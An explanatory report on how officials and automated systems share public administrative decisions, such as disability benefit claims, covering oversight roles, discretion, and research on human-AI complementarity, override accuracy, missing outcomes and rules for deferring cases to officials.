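# Human Intervention in Semi-Automated Administrative Decisions: What the Research Finds

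## How officials and automated systems share administrative decisions

An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public authority about a particular person or firm, such as granting an unemployment benefit, refusing a building permit or opening a tax investigation. According to Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, some authorities were already calculating personal income tax by partly or wholly automated means in the 1970s. Software now also scores claims, recommends outcomes, summarises files and drafts letters.

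A decision is *semi-automated* when both a system and an official contribute to it before it takes effect. It is *fully automated* when it takes effect without an official considering the case. The official is the public employee who makes, approves or reviews the decision. The system is the software, which may apply fixed rules or use machine learning to derive patterns from past cases. Røhl cites a Swedish National Audit Office estimate that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, 121 million of them fully automated. Officials contributed to the other 16 million or so. Røhl points out that these figures are hard to judge without knowing how many decisions the agencies made in total. The figures also count a routine payment notice the same as a refusal that leaves someone without their income.

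Suppose a former delivery driver with a spinal injury claims disability benefit. A system uses her medical certificates, earnings and earlier claims to produce a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a later event, in this case that a medical reassessment in two years would find her fit for work. Her score is 71 out of 100. If an official opens the file, sees the score, reads the certificates and then grants or refuses the benefit, the decision is semi-automated. If the authority had instead set the system to refuse every claim above 70 and send the letter without an official's involvement, the decision would have been fully automated. A refusal that an official approves with a click, without opening the file, is harder to classify, and courts and regulators have had to work out when such a click counts as human involvement.

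### Degrees of automation

Ulrik Roehl (also spelled Røhl), a former manager in Danish government, sorted the uses of such systems into types, which he and Crompvoets present as a range in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (2025). At the low end, the system only gathers and presents data, so that the official sees the van driver's certificates and earnings on one screen. At the next level, it suggests what to do next, such as asking her doctor for a newer scan. Further along, it suggests the decision itself, and beyond that point it makes the decision. At the far end, Roehl places autonomous decisions, which involve unsupervised learning, where the software finds groupings in the data without labelled examples. The van driver's claim falls somewhere in the middle, because a score of 71 is more than a fact from her file but less than a recommendation to refuse.

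One authority may use a single system in several of these ways. Roehl and Crompvoets studied four policy areas in Denmark. The closest to the van driver's claim is illness benefit in two municipalities, with about 40,000 decisions a year. A rule-based system there makes the simple decisions itself. When a case calls for discretion or lacks essential data, the system suggests steps to an official, who carries them out and returns the case to the system. In illness benefit, farm subsidies and property valuation, 70 to 80 per cent of decisions were fully automated. In work retention, which concerns people returning to employment after long illness, officials handled all of the roughly 120,000 decisions a year. The system compiled data and suggested steps, and officials talked with people fairly often to judge whether they could go back to work.

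### Four places where people act

The official who decides the van driver's claim is only one of the people whose judgement shapes the outcome. *From Human Intervention to Human Involvement*, a review of the academic literature, separates four roles, listed below under the labels used in OwnYourAI's summary. The review argues that focusing on intervention, where someone checks an output at one point, leaves out the design of the system and its supervision over time.

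| Where people act | Label in the review | Task in the disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the system | Human in control | Choosing what the score predicts, which data feed it and what follows from each score |
| Deciding the case | Human in the loop | Reading the file and the score, then granting or refusing |
| Supervising many cases | Human on the loop | Watching refusal rates and complaints, and stopping the system if they go wrong |
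| Reviewing on request | Human out of the loop | Reconsidering the refusal after the claimant objects |

These labels are not used consistently. Many engineers use "out of the loop" for a system that runs with nobody intervening. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) likens the vocabulary to the Tower of Babel and proposes looking at the causal structure of the decision instead. In practice, this means asking what happens if the official does nothing. If the van driver's claim then stays undecided, the official's part is constitutive, because there is no decision without it. If the refusal goes out at midnight unless somebody stops it, the official's part is corrective. Two offices could both describe their staff as "in the loop" even if the staff's part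 is constitutive in one and corrective in the other.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three forms of human oversight. Having officials approve every case gives them the most control but is the slowest, and when there are too many cases they start approving them without properly checking. Having officials supervise many cases is faster, but it depends on their staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. Reviewing the system's overall performance works for any number of cases but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining all three according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for decisions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. A disability claim would usually meet both criteria.

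When review happens only on request, the claimant has to start it. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), objects that people must ask for review after a decision has already harmed them, and that getting a remedy can be slow and onerous. The van driver may have gone months without income by then. She may also need help to object. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes the design of an interface with which social counsellors could understand and contest the output of a welfare fraud detection system. It finds that contesting a decision involves counsellors, clients and agencies together, which suggests that a right to review helps a claimant more if she has a counsellor.

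The people who design a system and those who decide cases with it may also want different things. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) calls the designers strategic decision-makers, a group that includes politicians and regulators who set long-term goals, and calls those who decide cases practical decision-makers. A ministry might choose the reassessment score to spend less on claimants who will recover anyway. An official who grants every claim from a person in visible pain changes what the system does in practice, whatever the ministry intended. That could be a fault or the reason for having an official, depending on what the official is there to do.

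### What the system hands over

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people have written down, such as a minimum number of years of contributions. It lists which conditions the claimant meets or fails, and the official can check each one against the file. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) presents a system of this kind, with the allocation of school places in Spain as its example. The software verifies the points that regulation settles, then lists the lawful options among which the responsible body may choose, with a justification for each. Officials may also review only some applications. According to the entry on childcare benefit in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, software calculates the allowance, and an official looks at an application only when data are missing, a technical error occurs or as part of an audit.

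A predictive score gives the official a number but no rule. If the score is accurate on average, the van driver's 71 means that about 71 in 100 past claimants with records like hers later proved fit for work. The official cannot verify that from her file, but can look for a difference between her and those claimants that is missing from the data, such as a failed operation last month. Another problem is that the score predicts her condition in two years, while her entitlement may depend on what she can do now.

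A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, such as a one-page summary of a long medical file or a draft refusal with reasons. An error in such a text may be an omission. If the summary leaves out a specialist's letter, an official will find out only by going back to the file.

There is some evidence that these differences matter less than they seem to. For *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration*, Roehl (2023) interviewed 43 insiders of Danish public administration. Most of the risks and opportunities they named concerned how far a decision was automated, and few concerned a particular technique. But the interviews took place before language models were widely used in offices, and they record what managers and policy-makers perceived, so they are weaker evidence of how officials check a summary.

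### Where discretion sits

Discretion is the freedom that law and practice leave an official to choose between outcomes in a case. It lets officials take account of context and specific circumstances, as Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis note, but it can also lead them to treat people differently. Work on public services described both effects before the systems discussed here existed.

The classic account of discretion among front-line officials is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare caseworkers and others who deal directly with the public. They have more demand than time, and their goals are often vague or in conflict, so they develop routines for rationing their attention, sorting people into types and simplifying the job until they can do it. Lipsky argued that these routines, repeated over thousands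 of encounters, are the policy citizens actually receive, whatever the statute provides. He also thought rules could not remove this discretion, partly because the situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme and partly because the work requires responding to the person. On this account, officials who receive a risk score fit it into their existing shortcuts rather than simply obeying or ignoring it. A busy official may use it to decide which files to read properly.

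Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, argued in 2002 that the street-level official had almost disappeared from some agencies. In the Dutch systems they examined, for student grants and minor traffic fines, officials first judged cases themselves. Later they worked at screens that led them through the questions (a "screen-level" bureaucracy), and finally the computer handled almost every case from start to finish (a "system-level" one). Discretion moved to the people who turn legislation into software. They decide what counts as income or how the program treats a missing form, and each choice settles thousands of cases before any claimant applies. In the van driver's case, the important choices may be the decisions to predict recovery at all and to flag claims above 70.

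The argument fits the large agencies to which Bovens and Zouridis applied it, which make routine decisions in bulk. It fits Danish work retention badly, because officials there still met people and judged their abilities. Law can also preserve discretion. Roehl and Crompvoets explain that where the rules require an authority to weigh individual circumstances, it may not leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from a general policy. According to the s(LAW) paper, most legal scholars in Spain reject full automation wherever an authority exercises discretionary powers. In *Digital Discretion* (2022), Ranerup and Henriksen studied Swedish social services that had introduced robotic process automation, which is software that carries out clerical steps. They describe a shift to a digital mode of discretion, in which both people and technology have agency.

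### Reasons for keeping an official

People who want an official in the process want different things from that official. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine possible roles, according to Clark's summary, and argues that policy-makers should say which ones they intend before they write a rule. Four reasons for involving an official come up most often for administrative decisions.

Officials most often intervene to correct errors. For example, a certificate may belong to another patient, or the system may have misread a date. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes the standard view that the person monitoring an algorithm should ideally step in when it is wrong or discriminatory and leave its correct and fair decisions alone. Both tasks are hard. Officials may show automation bias, following a system's output without seeking or heeding evidence against it, and they may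 also overrule sound advice.

A second reason for human intervention is to fit the decision to the person, even if the system has made no mistake. The van driver's score of 71 may accurately describe people with her record, but she may be one of the 29 in 100 who don't fit the pattern. Clark's summary classes both this tailoring and the repair of factual errors as "corrective", but they require different things of an official. An official can correct a date with access to the right document, but seeing that a general pattern doesn't hold for this claimant requires knowledge of her life that may not be in any document, and usually a conversation with her.

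Officials also give reasons for decisions. A claimant who learns why she lost can correct a false premise or prepare an appeal, but she cannot do this if she is told only that her score was 71. An official who does not understand the score can add little, so keeping an official involved for this purpose helps only if the official can state the grounds for the decision.

Finally, someone must be responsible for the decision. Roehl and Crompvoets describe a principle of non-delegation, under which an authority may not pass responsibility for its decisions to the software supplier or use the computer's output as an excuse. Naming a responsible person does not satisfy the principle by itself. A manager who neither understands the system nor can change it is responsible in name only, according to the view of meaningful control in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

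These reasons can conflict. An official who listens to the van driver and explains the refusal may help her even if officials as a group are slightly less accurate than the score. Another official might improve accuracy by correcting data errors without ever speaking to a claimant. A study that measures only error rates therefore tests the first reason well but provides little evidence about the last two.

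### Who studies the question

Scholars of public administration mostly interview officials and follow cases inside agencies, as Roehl did. These methods show how work and responsibility change, but seldom whether the resulting decisions were right. A behavioural branch of the field borrows from psychology and runs experiments on how officials and citizens respond to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this branch should take cognitive biases related to algorithms seriously. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they often use invented cases, so nobody risks losing a benefit.

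Sociologists observe how officials use automated systems. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. Legal scholars ask what authorities owe the people affected by their decisions. *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (Conticelli, 2026) compares a hypothetical fully automated welfare decision with a hypothetical semi-automated licensing decision to examine how each may erode the rights to be heard, to receive adequate reasons and to have meaningful human oversight.

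Researchers in human-computer interaction build and test ways for officials and automated systems to share decisions. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as mediation of an algorithm's output by someone with the competence and authority to change it, and examines how the configuration of decision-makers affects people's sense of fairness. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026), 43 people renewed an identity card and applied for social housing at a kiosk, with AI deciding alone, AI deciding under human supervision, or a human deciding with AI advice. The measurements showed no significant differences between the three, but with so few participants this is only weak evidence of no effect. In interviews, people said they wanted a real conversation before the decision and help with an appeal after it.

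Economists use agencies' own records, often covering tens of thousands of cases, to compare what officials decided with what happened to the people afterwards. The most informative field studies of risk scores, many of them from child protection, use this kind of data. The main difficulty is that a decision can prevent the agency from recording the outcome needed to test it. If an official refuses a van driver's claim, she is not reassessed two years later, so the records never show whether she would have been fit for work.

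## What complementarity means and how it is measured

If an authority eventually learns the right answer to every claim it decides, it can compare the accuracy of officials working alone, the system working alone, and officials who see the system's output before deciding. The combination shows *augmentation* if it does better than the officials alone, even if it does worse than the system alone. It shows *complementarity*, which many researchers call synergy, if it does better than both.

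Augmentation is easy to achieve when the system is more accurate than the officials. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that people can then improve simply by following the advice every time, so it is unclear why they should be involved unless there are legal or ethical reasons. In public administration there often are. If the law requires an official to decide, the authority cannot use the system alone, so it mainly needs to know whether the system improves the official's decisions. But an authority that describes its officials as a safeguard against the system's errors is making a stronger claim, that they make the system's decisions more accurate, and evidence of augmentation does not support it.

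### Counting right and wrong overrides

Take a decision with only two outcomes, grant or refuse. If an official accepts the system's output, the decision is exactly as good as the output. If the official overrides it, a wrong output becomes a right decision and a right output becomes a wrong one. The whole difference between the combination and the system therefore comes from overrides:

*joint accuracy = system accuracy + share of cases rightly overridden − share of cases wrongly overridden*

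It follows that overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 similar claims. The system alone would decide 850 correctly, and officials alone would decide 800 correctly. Officials in the north office override 100 outputs, of which 60 were wrong and 40 were right. They end with 850 + 60 − 40 = 870 correct decisions, which is better than either the system or the officials alone. Officials in the south office also correct 60 errors, but they override 90 correct outputs, so they end with 820 correct decisions. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the result is better than officials alone but worse than the system alone. A ministry that counted only corrected errors would rate the two offices equally.

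*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which concerns replacing the most common of several answers, writes the same identity as the override rate multiplied by the difference between the shares of right and wrong overrides. This gives the north office a gain of 2 percentage points, or 10 per cent × (60 − 40), and the south office a loss of 3, or 15 per cent × (40 − 60). The paper also covers decisions with more than two possible outcomes, in which some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, as when an official raises a monthly benefit from €400 to €450 but the claimant should receive €500.

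An authority's override rate shows how often its officials change the system's output, but not whether those changes improve its decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. Their joint accuracy could be anywhere from 33 to 100 per cent, depending on which outputs they reject. Likewise, the south office's accuracy with 150 overrides could have been anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent.

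### When one error costs more than another

So far every error has counted the same. But if the authority wrongly refuses the van driver's claim, she may go without income for months, while a wrongful payment costs the authority money it may not recover. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives each type of error its own weight and adds up the weighted errors. The best arrangement can then depend on the weights.

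Suppose the north office is strict. All of its overrides turn grants into refusals, so it stops 60 wrongful payments but refuses 40 people who should have been paid. The south office is lenient, and all of its overrides turn refusals into grants. The last column below counts a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a wrongful payment.

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors | Weighted cost |
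|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 80 | 70 | 150 | 310 |
| Officials alone | 50 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| North office with system | 120 | 10 | 130 | 370 |
| South office with system | 20 | 160 | 180 | 220 |

The south office now beats both the system and the officials alone, while the north office, which made the fewest errors, does worst of all. The results reverse once a wrongful refusal counts more than one and a half times as much as a wrongful payment. Then the south office's overrides do more good than harm, and the north office's do the opposite.

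The requirement that more than half of overrides be right also changes. With a weight of three on wrongful refusals, turning a refusal into a grant is worthwhile if it is right more than one time in four, and turning a grant into a refusal only if it is right more than three times in four. The first threshold is one in four because three wrongful grants count as much as one wrongful refusal. An authority could reasonably ask its officials for much stronger grounds for refusing a claim the system would pay than for paying one it would refuse.

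The choice of weights depends on how a society compares leaving a person without support with paying out money by mistake. Statisticians cannot settle that, but they can work out which weights favour which arrangement. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a statistical test that finds the range of weights for which people with advice do better than people without it. The weights can also be used to design the advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a rule under which the system recommends an outcome only where unaided people make so many serious mistakes that recommending the opposite can only improve results.

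### Where a gain can come from

If officials and the system made exactly the same errors, no way of combining their judgments could improve accuracy. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces differences between human and system errors to two sources, information and ability. An official may learn in an interview that the van driver's operation failed, while the system has records of thousands of earlier claims, more than any official could remember. Given the same file, the system may be able to weigh dozens of facts more consistently, and the official may be able to notice that two doctors are describing the same injury in different words.

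The room for improvement depends on how much the officials' errors overlap with the system's. Suppose officials alone would be right about 90 of the 150 claims that the system gets wrong. Since they are right about 800 claims in total, they must be wrong about 140 that the system gets right. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would decide 940 claims correctly. Hemmer and colleagues call the possible improvement *complementarity potential* and the part that people achieve the *complementarity effect*. They also count the 60 claims that both get wrong as potential, because discussion might lead to an answer that neither had. This is hard to achieve in a yes-or-no decision, because the official and the system already agree on those claims.

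Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in a separate online experiment. In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw a model's predictions and then gave final estimates. The model used each house's street, city, size and number of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph, which the model did not have. The model's average error was about $163,000. Participants with only the model's information ended with an average error of about $160,000, too close to the model's to count as an improvement. Those who also had the photograph ended with an average error of about $148,000, a clear improvement on the model, even though their first estimates were off by about $201,000 on average.

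The second experiment concerned ability. In it, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with help from one of two models: an ordinary one, or a complementary one trained to do well on images that people find difficult. The researchers chose the 15 images so that the models would be equally accurate on them, and each was wrong on 27 per cent. People alone were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Their error rate fell to 25 per cent with the ordinary model and to 15 per cent with the complementary one. Across the full set of test images, however, the complementary model had a higher error rate than the ordinary one, 34 per cent against 27. An authority buying a system might therefore do better with one that is slightly less accurate alone, if it does well on the cases its officials find difficult.

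Advice can make decisions worse when the person and the system share information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats a system's advice as independent evidence even though both rely partly on the same facts. An official might read in the van driver's certificates that her doctors expect a good recovery, then take her score of 71 as confirmation. If the score is high because of those same certificates, the official has counted the doctors' opinion twice. In the model, even weak advice helps if the overlap is small. With moderate overlap, weak advice makes decisions worse than no advice, and only a much better system avoids this harm. With high overlap, it is always best to let either the person or the system decide alone. This result is theoretical, but it explains how accurate advice can make the person who receives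 it less accurate.

### Knowing whose judgement to trust

A difference in errors helps only if someone can tell, in a particular case, who is more likely to be right. In the example above, officials and the system disagree about 230 claims, and the officials are right about 90 of them, or 39 per cent. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one side of every disagreement is right, so whoever is less accurate overall must be wrong in most of the disagreements. Officials who always insisted on their own view would return to their own accuracy of 80 per cent. To improve on the system, they have to identify the disagreements in which they are right and defer to the system in the others.

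Two recent studies suggest that it is hard to decide when to use the human's answer and when to use the AI's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or whether an AI system's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 per cent. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78 per cent. The researchers tested rules for choosing between the two sources across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

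Helping people before they answered did not solve the problem either. One form of assistance split each question into parts and filled in those the model was confident about. The panels' overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but on questions that Google's Gemini model got wrong it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. People had become more accurate by becoming more like the model, which made them less useful as a check on it. These results come from comparisons between groups, not a strict test of cause. The questions also came from tests on which models still did fairly badly, which left more errors for people to correct.

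*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found less room for complementarity. People were right about half the time, and the model, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9 per cent of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Passing questions to people when the model's confidence was low raised accuracy by just 0.4 points, because its confidence was often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. An authority that sends officials only its system's low-confidence cases could face the same difficulty.

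### What the experiments find on average

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 74 papers, selected from 5,126, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

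The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The typical experiment thus found augmentation without complementarity, as in the south office.

The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = +0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), although still much better than people alone (+0.74). Results also varied by task, with a loss when the task was to choose between fixed options (−0.27) and a gain when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain rests on only 34 effects and could be due to chance. Granting or refusing a benefit is a choice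 between fixed options, the type of task that showed losses, while drafting the letter is closer to the creative tasks that may show gains.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. By the override identity, participants made four more wrong overrides than right ones for every 100 hotel reviews. For every 100 bird images, they made 17 more right overrides than wrong ones, although the AI had made only 27 errors for them to correct.

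Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This fits the hotel and bird results, but Vaccaro and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. The split is also only a tendency, since people in the house-price experiment who were worse than the model improved on it once they had the photograph.

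The meta-analysis has several limits as a guide to running a benefits office. The effects varied enormously between experiments, and most of that variation is unexplained. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the researchers chose tasks that may not resemble agency work. Studies that found people improving with AI seem to have been easier to publish, so the +0.64 estimate may be too high, though tests for this bias found no such problem with the −0.23 estimate. Many experiments also measured performance with a single accuracy score. Vaccaro and colleagues note that where rare errors are extremely harmful, as in bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people who prevent them even if the AI is more accurate on average.

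The studies are also old. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which could have meant that the losses were disappearing.

### Newer and stronger systems

Later evidence does not support this. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a new meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), limited to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier work. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 effects could contribute to the second figure, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. When the researchers removed unusual experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

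AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system found no wrong numbers in another 30, so large errors seem unlikely but small ones could remain. The researchers also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based tools, which is a more important limit here. The newer analysis therefore applies to a system that summarises the van driver's file or drafts her refusal, and the older one is the better guide to her risk score.

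In the 2024 results, people who were better than the AI gained from working with it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the people were stronger. It is therefore less certain that skilled people gain much from the help of a weaker generative AI system. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways.

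*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), however, did find complementarity. It analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o alone 71 per cent, and together they did better than either. With GPT-4o, people changed a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29 per cent of questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6 per cent. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have copied its answers.

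The conversation seems to have mattered, because when Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation, they found gains where the AI was right and losses on every question where it was wrong. An official who sees only a score of 71 is in much the same position. An official who can ask a system which certificate supports its conclusion is closer to the people who had a conversation, but the comparison is limited because a person can work out the answer to a physics question but not what someone's health will be in two years.

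If the split holds, people will reduce accuracy on more tasks as systems improve. There will also be fewer errors for them to correct. Suppose a system is right about 980 of 1,000 claims. If officials corrected all 20 errors but wrongly overrode 3 per cent of the correct outputs, they would add about 29 new errors and lower overall accuracy. Amin and colleagues similarly find in their model that the system alone eventually does best if systems keep improving and people do not get better at using them.

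Officials can still add to a very accurate system when they know something it lacks. Even a more accurate score cannot reflect the failed operation if nobody has recorded it in the file. As systems improve, a second opinion based on the same documents loses much more value than new information does. In the child protection trial discussed later, officials had information about families that the score did not include.

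### Outcomes that nobody observes

All these calculations require knowing the right answer. Experimenters can use questions with known answers, but an agency often cannot find out whether its refusals were correct, because it reassesses only the claimants whose benefit it granted. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

It also makes it harder for officials to learn whom to trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Combinations tended to do better in those studies (*g* = +0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback to test its effect. Berger and colleagues think the meta-analysis therefore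 underestimates what people could achieve with practice. They may be right, but officials who refuse claims usually work without such feedback, so the studies without it may be closer to their jobs in this respect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can recover part of the missing information. Suppose an authority divides 2,000 claims at random and shows officials the score for only half of them. Two years later it reassesses everyone who received the benefit:

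| | Granted, still unfit for work | Granted, now fit for work | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims without the score | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| 1,000 claims with the score | 580 | 110 | 310 |

If a payment counts as a mistake when the claimant is fit for work after two years, the score prevented 30 wrongful payments. Nobody knows how many of the people refused were still unfit. But because the claims were divided at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would still be unfit after two years. With the score, 20 more of them received the benefit, so about 20 fewer must have been refused. The score therefore prevented about 50 errors in all, though the total number of errors is unknown. The method assumes that showing officials the score affects claimants only through the officials' decisions.

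The trial shows less precisely how the system would have performed alone. Where the system would have granted a claim that officials refused, there is no outcome to check, so researchers can calculate only the highest and lowest error rates that fit the data. Missing outcomes therefore make complementarity harder to establish than augmentation. This is a problem for an authority that wants to know whether its officials protect anyone from the system.

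The limits can still be narrow enough to be useful. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk assessment in a random half of cases. The judge made about as many errors with the recommendations as without them. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting failures to appear in court and new violent crimes, mainly because the system recommended cash bail too often.

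### Outcomes that people dispute

Even a complete set of outcomes may measure the wrong thing. Hemmer and colleagues assume that each case has a correct answer that can be revealed later. But if the van driver's eligibility depends on whether she can work at the time of the decision, a reassessment two years later does not show whether the decision was correct. Suppose that 40 of the 90 "wrong" overrides in the south office were grants to people who could not work at the time and later recovered. Under the law, those officials were right and the system was wrong. If the other labels stay the same, the system's accuracy falls from 85 to 81 per cent and the south office's rises from 82 to 86. The office now appears to improve the system's decisions rather than worsen them, only because the definition of an error has changed.

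The benefit may also affect the outcome. The van driver might recover because the payments let her rest, whereas without them she would have gone back to driving and injured herself again. An evaluator who saw only from the records that she had recovered would count the grant as a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because they consider only what would happen under one of the two decisions. Judging her case properly would require knowing both outcomes, which researchers can estimate only with stronger assumptions.

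Where the law leaves officials discretion, there may be no single correct answer. Two officials could read the same file, give different weight to the van driver's age and her chances of retraining, and reach opposite decisions that are both lawful. A researcher who labels either decision an error has taken a side. An authority can still check whether each official considered the relevant facts, gave reasons and treated similar claimants alike, but an accuracy score doesn't measure any of this.

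## Which cases reach an official

In the comparisons so far, an official looked at every claim. A large authority receives too many claims for that, so it has to choose which ones an official examines before the decision, which ones the system decides alone, and which ones an official sees only if the claimant objects. Even careful officials cannot correct errors in claims they do not see.

### A rule for passing cases on

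One approach is to let the system decide the claims it will probably get right and pass on the others. The system first produces a result and an estimate of the chance that the result is wrong. It multiplies that chance by the cost of an error, which gives the expected cost of deciding alone. It then makes the same calculation for an official, adds the cost of the official's time and picks the cheaper option. A claim goes to an official if

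*system's error rate × cost of an error > official's error rate × cost of an error + cost of review*

Suppose an error costs €2,000, a review costs €40 and officials get 3 per cent of claims wrong. Sending a claim to an official then has an expected cost of €100, made up of €60 for possible errors and €40 for the review. If the system has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong about the van driver's claim, leaving it to the system has an expected cost of €160, so an official should decide it. At 4 per cent the expected cost is €80, so the system should decide, even though an official would be more accurate. The two options cost the same when the system's chance of error is 5 per cent, which is the officials' 3 per cent error rate plus 2 percentage points for the review, since €40 is 2 per cent of €2,000.

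Whether a case should go to an official depends on how much an error would cost. If a wrongful refusal costs €6,000, a 4 per cent chance of one costs €240, while an official's decision costs €220. The system should then refer the refusal to an official, although it could have decided a grant with the same chance of error itself. Review can also impose costs on the claimant. If errors cost €2,000 again and waiting for an official costs the van driver more than €60, it is cheaper to leave even the 8 per cent claim with the system. An authority that counts only its own staff's time will therefore send too many cases to officials.

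Computer scientists have studied versions of this rule for decades. In 1970, C. K. Chow showed when a character-recognition program should decline to answer, given the cost of an error and the cost of declining. Chow's rule assumes that handing a case over always costs the same. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system also learns where the person does well or badly. This can lead the system to keep claims it would otherwise pass on, or the reverse. If officials get 12 per cent of a certain kind of claim wrong, passing one on costs €280, so the system should keep it even with an 8 per cent chance of error. If they get only 0.5 per cent of another kind wrong, passing one on costs €50, so they should take it even if the system's chance of error is only 4 per cent.

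Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) found a training method that approaches the best possible division of cases as the amount of data grows. But both papers relied heavily on simulated experts. To train such a system, a benefits office would need thousands of claims with both the official's decision and the correct one, and it seldom learns whether its refusals were correct.

### When the estimate of error is wrong

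The rule depends on *calibration*. About 4 per cent of the claims to which the system assigns a 4 per cent chance of error must turn out to be wrongly decided. If the true figure is 9 per cent, the system decides these claims at an expected cost of €180 each, although officials could have decided them for €100. Such estimates can be unreliable, as they were for the language model that Xu and colleagues tested.

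A system's estimates of its own errors can be accurate on average but too low for some groups of claimants. For example, a system might estimate a 4 per cent chance of error for each of 1,000 claims and get 40 wrong, as predicted. If 27 of those errors are among 900 claims with ordinary medical records and 13 are among 100 claims with records from abroad, the error rate is 3 per cent for the first group and 13 per cent for the second. An official should have seen all 100 claims with foreign records.

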